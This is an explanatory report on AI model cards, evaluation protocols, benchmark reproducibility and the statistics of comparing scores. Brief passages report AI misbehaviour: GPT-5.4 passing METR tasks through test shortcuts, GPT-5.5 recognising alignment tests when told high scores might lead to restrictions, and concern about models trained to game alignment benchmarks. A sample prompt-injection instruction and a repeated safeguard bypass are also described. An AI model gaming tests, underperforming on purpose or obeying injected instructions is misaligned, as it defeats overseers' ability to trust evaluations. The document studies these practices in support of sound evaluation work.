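# Publishing evaluation protocols, benchmark results and red-team findings for AI models

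## What model reports contain and why people ask for the tests to be published

When companies release an artificial intelligence (AI) model, they usually publish a document describing the tests they ran on it, the results and the risks they see. Developers call this document a model card or a system card, and "model report" is a general name for both. Model reports range from a page or two to more than 200 pages. Customers read them to choose between models, and researchers and regulators read them to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Because developers write these reports and run most of the tests in them, many outsiders want the tests published as well as the scores, in enough detail that someone else could check the results.

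### The vocabulary of testing

A simple program that decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling can illustrate most of the terms. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, tested such a program on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs labelled for smiling, age and gender. The labelled photographs served as a **benchmark**, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An answer was correct if it matched the photograph's smiling label. Benchmarks for today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, contain harder tasks. Humanity's Last Exam tests reasoning across academic subjects. Terminal-Bench tests programming work by agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a job over many steps.

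A **metric** is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number, and different metrics can give very different numbers for the same answers. Suppose 100 photographs in a set show a smiling person, and a program labels 120 photographs as smiles, 90 of them correctly. It has missed 10 of the 100 real smiles, which is a false negative rate of 10%. But 30 of its 120 "smile" labels are wrong, which is a false discovery rate of 25%. Mitchell and colleagues computed both rates for their smile-detection program. The false negative rate was higher for men than for women, and the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group. A single accuracy figure would not have shown either difference.

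An **evaluation protocol** is the full description of how a test is run. For the smile detector, it specified the photographs, which came from a portion of CelebA set aside for testing, and the cut-off score of 0.5 above which an answer counted as "smiling". Changing the cut-off changes the error rates. The protocol also estimated uncertainty by recomputing the error rates on many random resamples of the data. A language model needs a longer protocol. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a model reached 82 percent accuracy. A reader would still need to know details such as the versions of the dataset and the model, the format of the prompts, the scoring method, any exclusions and the date.

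**Red teaming** is a search for ways to make a model or its safeguards fail, with no fixed list of tasks. In one common exercise, a tester hides an instruction in a web page, such as "forward the user's emails", then asks an agent to summarise the page and checks whether it follows the instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

### From two pages to two hundred

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in response to failures that came to light only after products were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could learn very little about such errors from the documentation, if there was any. The model card, which the group presented at a conference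 in January 2019, was a record of one to two pages in nine sections, covering the model's version, intended uses, test data, results and caveats, among other things. Above all, they wanted developers to break results down by group, and by combinations such as age and gender, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for older men.

The documents have since grown, and they now cover the product around the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one trained model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to vetted people and organisations. A result for one may not hold for the other, so Anthropic states in each section which of them it tested. Companies still use the labels "model card"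 and "system card" loosely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covers a product that routes requests among several models, whereas Anthropic's system cards each centre on a model release. Among other corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced "model card" with "system card" on page 13.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) is typical of the company's current reports. It starts with the most serious risks, which Anthropic assesses under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for catastrophic harm. Anthropic judged that the model had capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. It also judged that the model was far from able to replace its research staff, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) was low. The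 next section, on cybersecurity, reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat two earlier Anthropic models on every cyber test in the card, and that the company saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack.

The next tests cover ordinary conduct: how often the model gives harmful answers, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how it handles child safety, mental health, elections and political topics. For the part that follows, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. The model helped with legitimate or ambiguous security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

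The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, follows the same order and then adds alignment, model welfare and capabilities, for seven areas in all. The alignment part draws heavily on an automated audit that puts the model through simulated situations, about 2,000 for Opus 5.5. The welfare part includes interviews with the model about its own circumstances. Benchmarks of ability, from software engineering to organic chemistry, fill only about 40 of the 200-odd pages, though the public tends to hear about them first. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, led with price and benchmark results. The order is fairly stable from one release to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card that Anthropic published in November, goes through the first five sections under the same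 headings.

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, but it also brings in outside evaluators. One evaluator of Opus 5.5 was METR (2026), an independent group that tests advanced models. METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The group had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR did not try to verify whether Anthropic had followed its own policies.

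### Two arguments for publishing the tests

One argument for publishing the tests is that it helps people compare models. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2018 that users could make well-informed comparisons if model cards became standard. When a developer publishes a score together with its protocol, other developers can test their models in the same way, or an outsider can rerun the test on all of them. Any remaining gap between the scores must then come from the models, because nothing else differs.

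Some reports omit the test protocol, and others describe it incorrectly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model succeeded 39 times out of 40 when asked to cut the loading times of a web app. Nobody could repeat the test from that sentence alone, because it does not identify the app, the prompt or the standard for success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the model had been trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had come from a reshuffled mix of the public training and test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set, on which it had not trained the model. A rival using the first chart would have been comparing its own model with one that might have seen some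 of the answers.

The matching step is also weak. Anthropic generally takes the figures for rival models in its Fable 5.1 card from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, and runs the tests itself only in some cases, so two numbers in one table may come from different testing methods. According to the AI Research Center, Stanford's HELM project found that the scores reported by developers, benchmark makers and third-party leaderboards could differ substantially or even conflict. Rerunning the tests would settle many such cases, but that requires access. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) praised the Opus 5.5 launch page as clear and specific but objected that nobody outside the company could check its answer, because Anthropic decides what customers may observe.

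The other argument is that when a developer or tester publishes a weakness, others can check whether their own systems share it, and someone can fix it or plan around it before it does harm. For example, a business that wants to run Opus 5.5 as a coding agent could learn from the agent result that the bare model refuses malicious requests less often than others, and add its own filters before launch. But someone at the business has to read the card, recognise that the finding applies to their set-up, and have the time and means to act.

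Developers also have to report the weaknesses they find. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page document with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro and found that both mentioned tests without giving the results.

Mitchell and colleagues included a case that comes close to the whole sequence. Their second sample card covers a program from Jigsaw that rates how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which users noticed only after release. The developers worked on the problem, and the card shows more even results for a later version. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that a card published at launch might have exposed the fault earlier, but the case does not test this.

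### Cotra's case for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, makes an argument for publication that does not depend on ranking models. By September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, there was much discussion of having outside bodies verify companies' safety claims. Cotra (2026) replied in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there was little to verify yet, because companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or refute. She argued that the field first needs more evidence from both companies and outside investigators, who should publish as much as possible of what their conclusions rest on. She gave three reasons.

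The first reason to publish is that companies can learn from each other's reports. Law and custom make it hard for competitors to share details in private, so they rely mainly on public documents. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' system cards to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring. By her account, the cards rarely give enough detail to be as useful as they could be, so companies have yet to gain most of this benefit.

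Publication also helps scientists outside AI companies contribute to safety standards. At present they know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much. Cotra wants them involved because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, and they gain less than company staff from moving fast. She expects standards written with their help to balance safety and speed differently.

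Her last reason is that publication lets outsiders check the evaluators. If an investigator publishes only a verdict about a company, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was rigorous or lenient. When the evidence and methods are public, other scientists can judge the work, and a company gains less by hiring a lenient evaluator. METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 tests gives readers some of what they need to judge its work. METR disclosed that Anthropic had not paid for the tests and had the chance to review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

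Cotra does not think complete transparency is achievable, because investigators have limited time and companies will insist on removing trade secrets. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Her argument rests on her experience in the field rather than a measured effect. It concerns investigations of one kind of risk, so it only partly applies to ordinary benchmark scores.

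Critics of publication, and some of its supporters, raise four main objections. Detailed findings can help people who want to misuse a model, which is one reason the AI Research Center accepts that some evidence should go only to trusted parties. Developers can train to a published test, and Cotra finds it hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. Checking results is also expensive. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, it cost $8,708.20 to run the model through the ten evaluations in the firm's index. Finally, a published document can reassure readers without informing them. Mitchell and colleagues doubted from the start that anyone could soon standardise model cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

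## Recording the protocol so that others can interpret and rerun a test

Two testers can run the same benchmark on the same model and report different scores because they made different choices, such as how to word the prompt, how long to let the model work and what to count as a correct answer. The evaluation protocol records those choices. Nine countries and the European Union describe how to design a protocol in *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside testers.

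### How LLaMA 65B got two scores on one test

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Three harnesses (software that feeds test items to a model and scores the answers) were in use for it: the original code from the benchmark's makers at UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and one from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the scores of eight models on all three. LLaMA 65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness.

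The harnesses determined the model's answer in different ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if some other token was more probable. HELM had the model write its answer and checked whether it matched the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete option, the letter followed by its full text, and took the most probable.

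Whether a model passes can depend on the rule used. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 50% and the letter C 30%. The original code marks the model right. Now suppose the model has a 40% chance of continuing with the exact text of option A after writing "A", and a 90% chance of continuing with the exact text of option C after writing "C". The complete options then have probabilities of 20% and 27%, so EleutherAI's harness marks the model wrong.

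The prompts differed slightly too. EleutherAI's, for instance, left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. Hugging Face did not measure how much each difference contributed. But the original code and HELM agreed to within a tenth of a point on LLaMA 65B despite differences in wording, so small wording changes probably do not explain a gap of 15 points. Users on Hugging Face's forum pointed to another cause, a fault in how EleutherAI's harness handled LLaMA's tokens, and reported that scores looked normal after a fix.

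No fixed correction could have converted one set of scores into the other. EleutherAI's harness gave LLaMA 65B a lower score than HELM did, but it gave a weaker model, GPT-NeoX-20B, a higher one. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25.6% on HELM, roughly chance, and 33.3% on EleutherAI's harness. The harness also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA 65B, whereas HELM put Falcon more than six points behind. Hugging Face remarked that someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA 65B could have tested it with the wrong harness and concluded that the training had failed.

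EleutherAI's volunteers later changed their harness to match the original code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) retested the major models with the same five worked examples per subject, used the same prompts for all except Claude, and published every prompt and answer.

### The purpose of the test

A protocol should start with the claim the tester hopes to support, because the right settings depend on it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about the most a model can do, how models compare, and how well safeguards hold. To find the most a model can do, testers should give it the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science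 also wants the same scoring for every model, but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to get each model's best performance. If a protocol doesn't state its purpose, a reader may mistake a score from a plain, shared set-up for the limit of a model's ability.

### The model, the prompt and the settings

A product name such as GPT-4o covers several dated releases, so the record needs the full identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Otherwise someone who reruns the test a few months later may be testing a different model. The record should also include the reasoning effort, if the tester can set it, and how the tester accessed the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared record format, notes that the same trained model can give different results through different companies' servers or under different versions of the software that runs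 it.

The record should include the whole prompt, with any standing instructions and worked examples. Worked examples show the model what form of answer to give, and without them it may give the right answer as a phrase when the harness is set up to score a letter. The number of examples can vary widely even within one developer's results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) collected the published scores of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Those tests used eight worked examples on one mathematics benchmark, four on another, fifteen on a test of factual knowledge and none on MMLU. Another developer would have to use the same number on each benchmark before comparing scores.

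Testers often revise a prompt several times, for instance when the model misreads the task. The International Network asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. If they publish only the final prompt, readers cannot tell whether they fixed a misunderstanding or kept adjusting the prompt until they got a score they liked.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero the model always takes the most probable token, and at one it samples tokens according to their probabilities. If the record omits the temperature, someone who reruns the test and gets different answers cannot tell whether chance or a mistake caused the difference.

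A token limit caps how much the model may write. A low limit can cut off an answer before the model reaches its conclusion, and the harness then marks it wrong. For agents, the limit covers the whole task. When the UK government's AI Security Institute raised the limit on its simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and showed no sign of levelling off. OpenAI concludes that testers should describe a score that is still rising in this way as performance under a stated token limit, and call it a lower bound if they have pushed performance as far as they can.

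### Tools, attempts and safeguards

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. Batzner and colleagues give an example from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. With a scaffold called CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42.2%. With Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, Opus 4.1 fell to 42.2% and Opus 4.5 rose to 77.8%. An evaluator who left out the scaffold could use these results to show that the newer model was either much better or clearly worse.

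Small features of a scaffold can matter too. OpenAI found that its earlier model GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed the record of previous steps but kept what the task required. OpenAI now asks outside testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent. The request is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating a model, but it also suits OpenAI when testers compare its models with others.

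The number of attempts can change a score more than any other setting. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent try. A tester who allows one attempt will correctly report about 20%, while a tester who allows ten and counts any success will correctly report about 89%. For misuse, OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs $5, an attacker with a 20% chance would spend about $25 per success on average, which might not be an obstacle.

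Safeguards can make a model look less able than it is, for example when the model refuses a question about hacking and the harness counts the refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore wants reports to state how many results were affected by refusals. If testers switch the safeguards off, the score may show what the model can do but not what customers can get from the product. A report on a test of the safeguards themselves needs to state which ones were active and how hard the testers tried to beat them. Testers at the UK institute used Codex to build a harness that applied the same bypass to GPT-5.5 turn after turn. Simpler prompting might have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

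### How to describe the grading

A few lines of code can grade a multiple-choice test, but another language model often grades longer answers. The record should then include that model's version and full instructions, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises. A grader model that mistakes polite partial answers for refusals would inflate every refusal rate. The International Network therefore asks testers to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

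Graders also need a rule for cases where a model passes a task without solving it as intended. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the test, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI uses this case to argue that reports should say which successes the testers disqualified and why.

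A model may also do worse on purpose. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently when it doesn't. A report should therefore include both findings.

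Even a metric with a standard name can have several definitions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. At each step the model assigns some probability to the token that really comes next. The negative logarithms of those probabilities add up to the total loss, L, and the formula is:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

Perplexity depends on the total loss divided by N, the length of the text, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same total loss. The per-word figure is higher because a word often consists of several tokens, which makes N smaller. The two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word.

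Researchers use perplexity to check how much they damage a model when they compress it to make it cheaper to run. Someone who measured a perplexity of 8.79 per word after compression and compared it with a published 5.47 per token would think the damage was severe, even if compression had changed nothing. The choice between words and tokens also affects comparisons between models. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is about half of OPT-6.7B's when measured per token, but about 72% of it when measured per word.

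### The version of the test set

Benchmarks and their correct answers change over time. The Canadian government gives the example of "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?" A model may get this question wrong only because the answer key is older or newer than its training data. The record should therefore give the dataset's version and date, any items left out, and any departure from the standard form of the test.

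The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, shows how much the answer format can affect scores. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest possible score on the easier version, which would have hidden a real improvement.

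The two sets of results differ in more than the answer format, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI also could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after OpenAI's report. The report said that it used the single-answer form. Reed and colleagues, who were checking model reports against a checklist called STREAM, wanted it to also explain how that choice might affect the results. Such mismatches arise easily. Reed and colleagues' own chart shows the single-answer score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beside a human expert score from the harder version, with a warning only in the caption.

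### Rerunning HELM's published results

Even with a fairly detailed record, a rerun may not give the same results. Batzner and colleagues tested this by rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks on three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They compared the score for each test item with the one HELM had published. Each item was one question and one answer, which made this much simpler than rerunning an agent. They matched items using a code computed from the prompt and the correct answer, and this worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

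The other three combinations all involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark built from a dataset of product listings. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but no question appeared in both. HELM uses a fixed random seed to draw its questions from a table, so it selects the same questions only if the rows are in the same order. A newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, had changed that order. When the researchers went back to the older library versions, they got the official questions. If they had matched items by number, they would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

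The largest disagreement among the matched items was on a reasoning benchmark, where all of Pythia's official answers were blank and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real answers and got a few right. The protocol set the temperature to zero and stopped each answer at the first line break. In the official run, Pythia began every answer with a line break, so HELM threw away everything after it. HELM appears to have used a commercial server for that run, while the researchers ran the model on their own machines. The official results did not name the server, so the researchers had to infer it from HELM's code and surviving files.

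On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed between the official run and the rerun for each of the three models. The protocol set the temperature to one, so some disagreement was bound to happen. If a model has probability p of getting a question right on any run, two independent runs will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a hard question with p = 0.04, that is 92.3%. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but it isn't proven, because the official files kept only one answer per question while the rerun kept five.

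Several other combinations showed small differences, mostly in Pythia's answers, that the researchers could not explain. They could trace the larger problems only because HELM had published its item-level results. From averages alone, they would have seen that the scores differed, but not that Pythia's answers were blank or that the Entity-Matching questions had changed. The case is also a reason to include two fields in the protocol that few testers would think of: the versions of the supporting software and an identifier for each question based on its content.

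### Templates for the record

Several groups have proposed standard ways to record all this. *Every Eval Ever* stores each test run as a structured file. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Meta, offers a questionnaire about a benchmark and how it works. Dhar and colleagues' EvalCard is a short summary of a model's results, and *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances of an audit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has contributed a guide to good practice, NIST AI 800-2, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

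| Template | Proposed by | What it describes | Who fills it in or applies it | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Batzner and colleagues | One test run | Whoever ran the test, or a volunteer copying a published result | Little if the harness kept logs, since software converts them; more if not |
| Eval Factsheet | Bordes and colleagues | A benchmark and its method | The benchmark's makers | Up to 27 questions, answered once and reused in many model reports |
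| EvalCard | Dhar and colleagues | A model's main results | The developer, at release and after major changes | A short form, but slow for an outsider to reconstruct |
| Audit Card | Staufer and colleagues | An audit and its circumstances | The auditors | Extra time for teams that often have little to spare |
| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST | Good practice for automated benchmarks | Technical staff at any organisation that tests models | Staff time to follow it; use is voluntary |

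*Every Eval Ever* comes closest to what someone needs to rerun a test. It has fields for the generation settings, the tools and the harness, and an optional second file holds the item-level results. But a record can pass the automatic checks without a temperature, a token limit or the name of the service that ran the model, and most records in the collection don't name the service. Batzner and colleagues made these fields optional so that they could include older results. They keep conflicting results side by side, so both of LLaMA 65B's scores can appear, each with the name of its harness.

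Sharing records could also reduce the cost of checking results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 results in their collection would cost about $221,000 at mid-range prices. This figure depends heavily on assumptions such as 1,000 short questions per test, and their estimates range from about $4,000 to $368,000. The estimates exclude the extra cost of agent tests, which are among the most expensive to repeat.

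An EvalCard is easier to read but leaves out much of the protocol. For each score, it lists the ability tested, the benchmark, the metric and the prompting style. It has no fields for temperature, token limits or scaffolds, which would have to go in the footnotes. Filling in the card for OLMo 2 was slow, even though its developers are unusually open. Dhar and colleagues had to search cited papers and benchmark websites to find which metrics the developers had used. The only safety result was an average over six datasets, which could hide a bad result on any of them. Nobody has yet tested whether EvalCards help readers choose a model.

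An Audit Card records who the auditors were, how the developer chose and paid them, how much access and time they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work. The other templates mostly leave this information out. Auditors can add it to an existing report instead of writing a separate document. For the technical settings, Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to guidance written for each type of test.

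NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide, which builds on the draft, still linked to that version in July.

These templates work best together. A developer could link to a factsheet for each benchmark in its model reports instead of describing the benchmark again each time. It could also publish a full record of each run and add an audit section wherever outsiders did the testing.

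### A sample record

The result recorded below is invented, as are the company, model and benchmark. Larkfield tested its model Heron 2 on FormFill, a benchmark in which an agent completes a tax form from a folder of documents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare Heron 2 with Heron 1 under identical settings; not an estimate of the most either model can do |
| Tester | Larkfield staff; no outside review |
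| Model version | heron-2-2026-10-14, reasoning effort "medium" |
| Access route and date | Larkfield's public developer interface, November 3–4, 2026 |
| Dataset | FormFill 1.2 (June 2026), all 200 tasks; a content code identifies each task |
| Prompt | Standard FormFill prompt, unchanged; full text in the published files |
| Worked examples | Two, the same for every task and in the same order |
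| Temperature | 1.0 |
| Token limit | 200,000 per task; five tasks reached it and count as failures |
| Tools and scaffold | File reader and calculator; FormFill's standard agent loop, at most 40 steps; no internet access |
| Harness | FormFill runner 1.2.0; a published list gives the version of every supporting library |
| Attempts | One per task; two tasks restarted after server errors |
| Safeguards | The same filters as in the public product; six refusals, counted as failures |
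| Grader | A script checks the numbers against an answer key; the model kestrel-1-2026-08-02 grades the written explanations, using published instructions |
| Check on the grader | Two people regraded 50 forms and agreed with the automatic result on 48 |
| Metric | Share of forms with every number correct and an acceptable explanation; higher is better |
| Result | 143 of 200 forms, or 71.5% |
| Other checks | Staff read all 143 successful transcripts and found no shortcuts; they did not check whether the training data contained FormFill tasks |
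| Item-level results | Transcript and score for each of the 200 tasks, in the published files |

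## Deciding whether one model really scored higher than another

Suppose one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. A different 100 questions of the same kind might have put the first model ahead. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada uses this case to argue that almost every published score needs a confidence interval. If a tester drew many sets of 100 questions from the same large pool and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's score on the whole pool. Here the interval runs from about 74% to 89% for the first model and from about 79% to 92% for the second, so these figures alone give little reason to prefer the second.

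A reader can check that the protocols match, find the number of items and runs, compute the uncertainty in the scores, test whether the difference is statistically significant, and ask how many results went unreported.

### Check that the protocols match

Statistical analysis can't make scores from two different tests comparable. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores differed by 15 points because they were produced with different evaluation harnesses, and adding questions would only have made the estimate of that gap more precise. The reader should therefore compare the two protocols field by field before calculating anything.

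Published results often omit the settings needed to compare them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gathers published results and flags missing information. Among more than 100,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time. The original reports may include some of the missing settings, because the tool relies on a shared collection that volunteers copy results into. Still, a gap of two or three points between scores from different organisations is weak evidence that one model really scored higher unless both protocols are public.

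### Find the number of items and runs

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a tester needs four times as many to halve it. This holds only if the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, reports the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) for an Anthropic model on DROP. It was 0.44 points with every question treated as independent and 1.34 points with questions grouped by passage, so the first figure makes the score look about three times as precise as it is.

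Adding questions reduces the margin of error more than repeating the same ones. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the chance involved in which questions the benchmark contains. In one of Miller's examples, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. Running the same questions ten times would cut the margin of error by about 37%, while running ten times as many questions once would cut it by 68%.

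Some testers set the temperature to zero so that every run gives the same answers. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. If a model at its normal temperature gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, then at zero it always gets the first right and the second wrong. The runs now agree perfectly, but the score depends more heavily on which questions are in the test.

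Miller also calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between two models. HumanEval, a well-known programming benchmark, has 164 questions.

### Compute the uncertainty

For a test that marks each of n independent items right or wrong, with a share p correct, the usual formulas are:

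standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

With 83 correct out of 100, the standard error is 3.8 points and the interval runs from 76% to 90%. The Canadian figures are slightly lower because they match a different formula, the Wilson interval, which works better for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. The simple formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when a model gets nothing wrong or when no attack in a red-team exercise succeeds, so testers need an upper bound instead.

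In the invented Heron 2 example, the score of 143 forms out of 200 has a margin of error of 6.3 percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers, but not for a faulty answer key or for training data that contained the tasks.

### Test the difference

Many readers compare two intervals and call the result a tie if they overlap. This is only a rough guide. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and score 83% and 87%, with results that break down as follows:

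| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 800 | 30 |
| First model wrong | 70 | 100 |

The intervals, 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, overlap slightly. But for the models to be equally good, the first score would have to be too low and the second too high, both by nearly the full margin, which is much less likely than either error alone. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin for the difference is √(2.3² + 2.1²), or about 3.1 points. The 4-point gap between the scores is larger than that.

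Even 3.1 is too cautious here, because both models answered the same questions. If the set happened to be hard, it pulled both scores down, and that part of the error disappears when the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question. The 900 questions on which the models agree then contribute nothing to the difference. Everything depends on the 30 that only the first model got right, b, and the 70 that only the second got right, c:

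95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n

This gives 1.9 points, so the second model's lead is between about 2 and 6 points. Two models tested on separate sets of questions would need about 2,600 questions each for the same precision.

If the models were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 70 would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. With only 100 questions in the same proportions, there would be 10 disagreements split 3 to 7, and a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time. The margins would then be 9.9 points for independent samples and 6.1 for paired ones, both too wide to separate the models. With 400 questions they would be 4.9 and 3.1, so a reader could tell the models apart only by pairing the results.

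That calculation requires the item-level results, or at least the two counts of 30 and 70; the two averages aren't enough. Miller asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores. He calls the gain in precision from pairing "free", since even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. But a developer that copies a rival's average from the rival's report, as Anthropic often does, can't calculate the paired difference unless the rival has also published its item-level results.

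### Ask how many results went unreported

All these formulas assume that the tester ran one test and published the result. Suppose instead that a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with an independent standard error of 2 points, and publishes only the highest score. On average that score will be about 3 points too high, compared with about 1 point for two variants and about 4.5 for fifty. The published margin of error would look normal in each case. Retesting the winner on fresh questions and reporting only the new score would remove the bias.

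Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. If a developer compares two equally good models on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. The reader therefore needs to know how many variants, prompts and benchmarks the developer tried.

### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known argument about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. It began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023. The operators, called LMArena at the time of the dispute and now Arena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strength from wins and losses. If model A scores d points more than model B, then:

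chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of votes.

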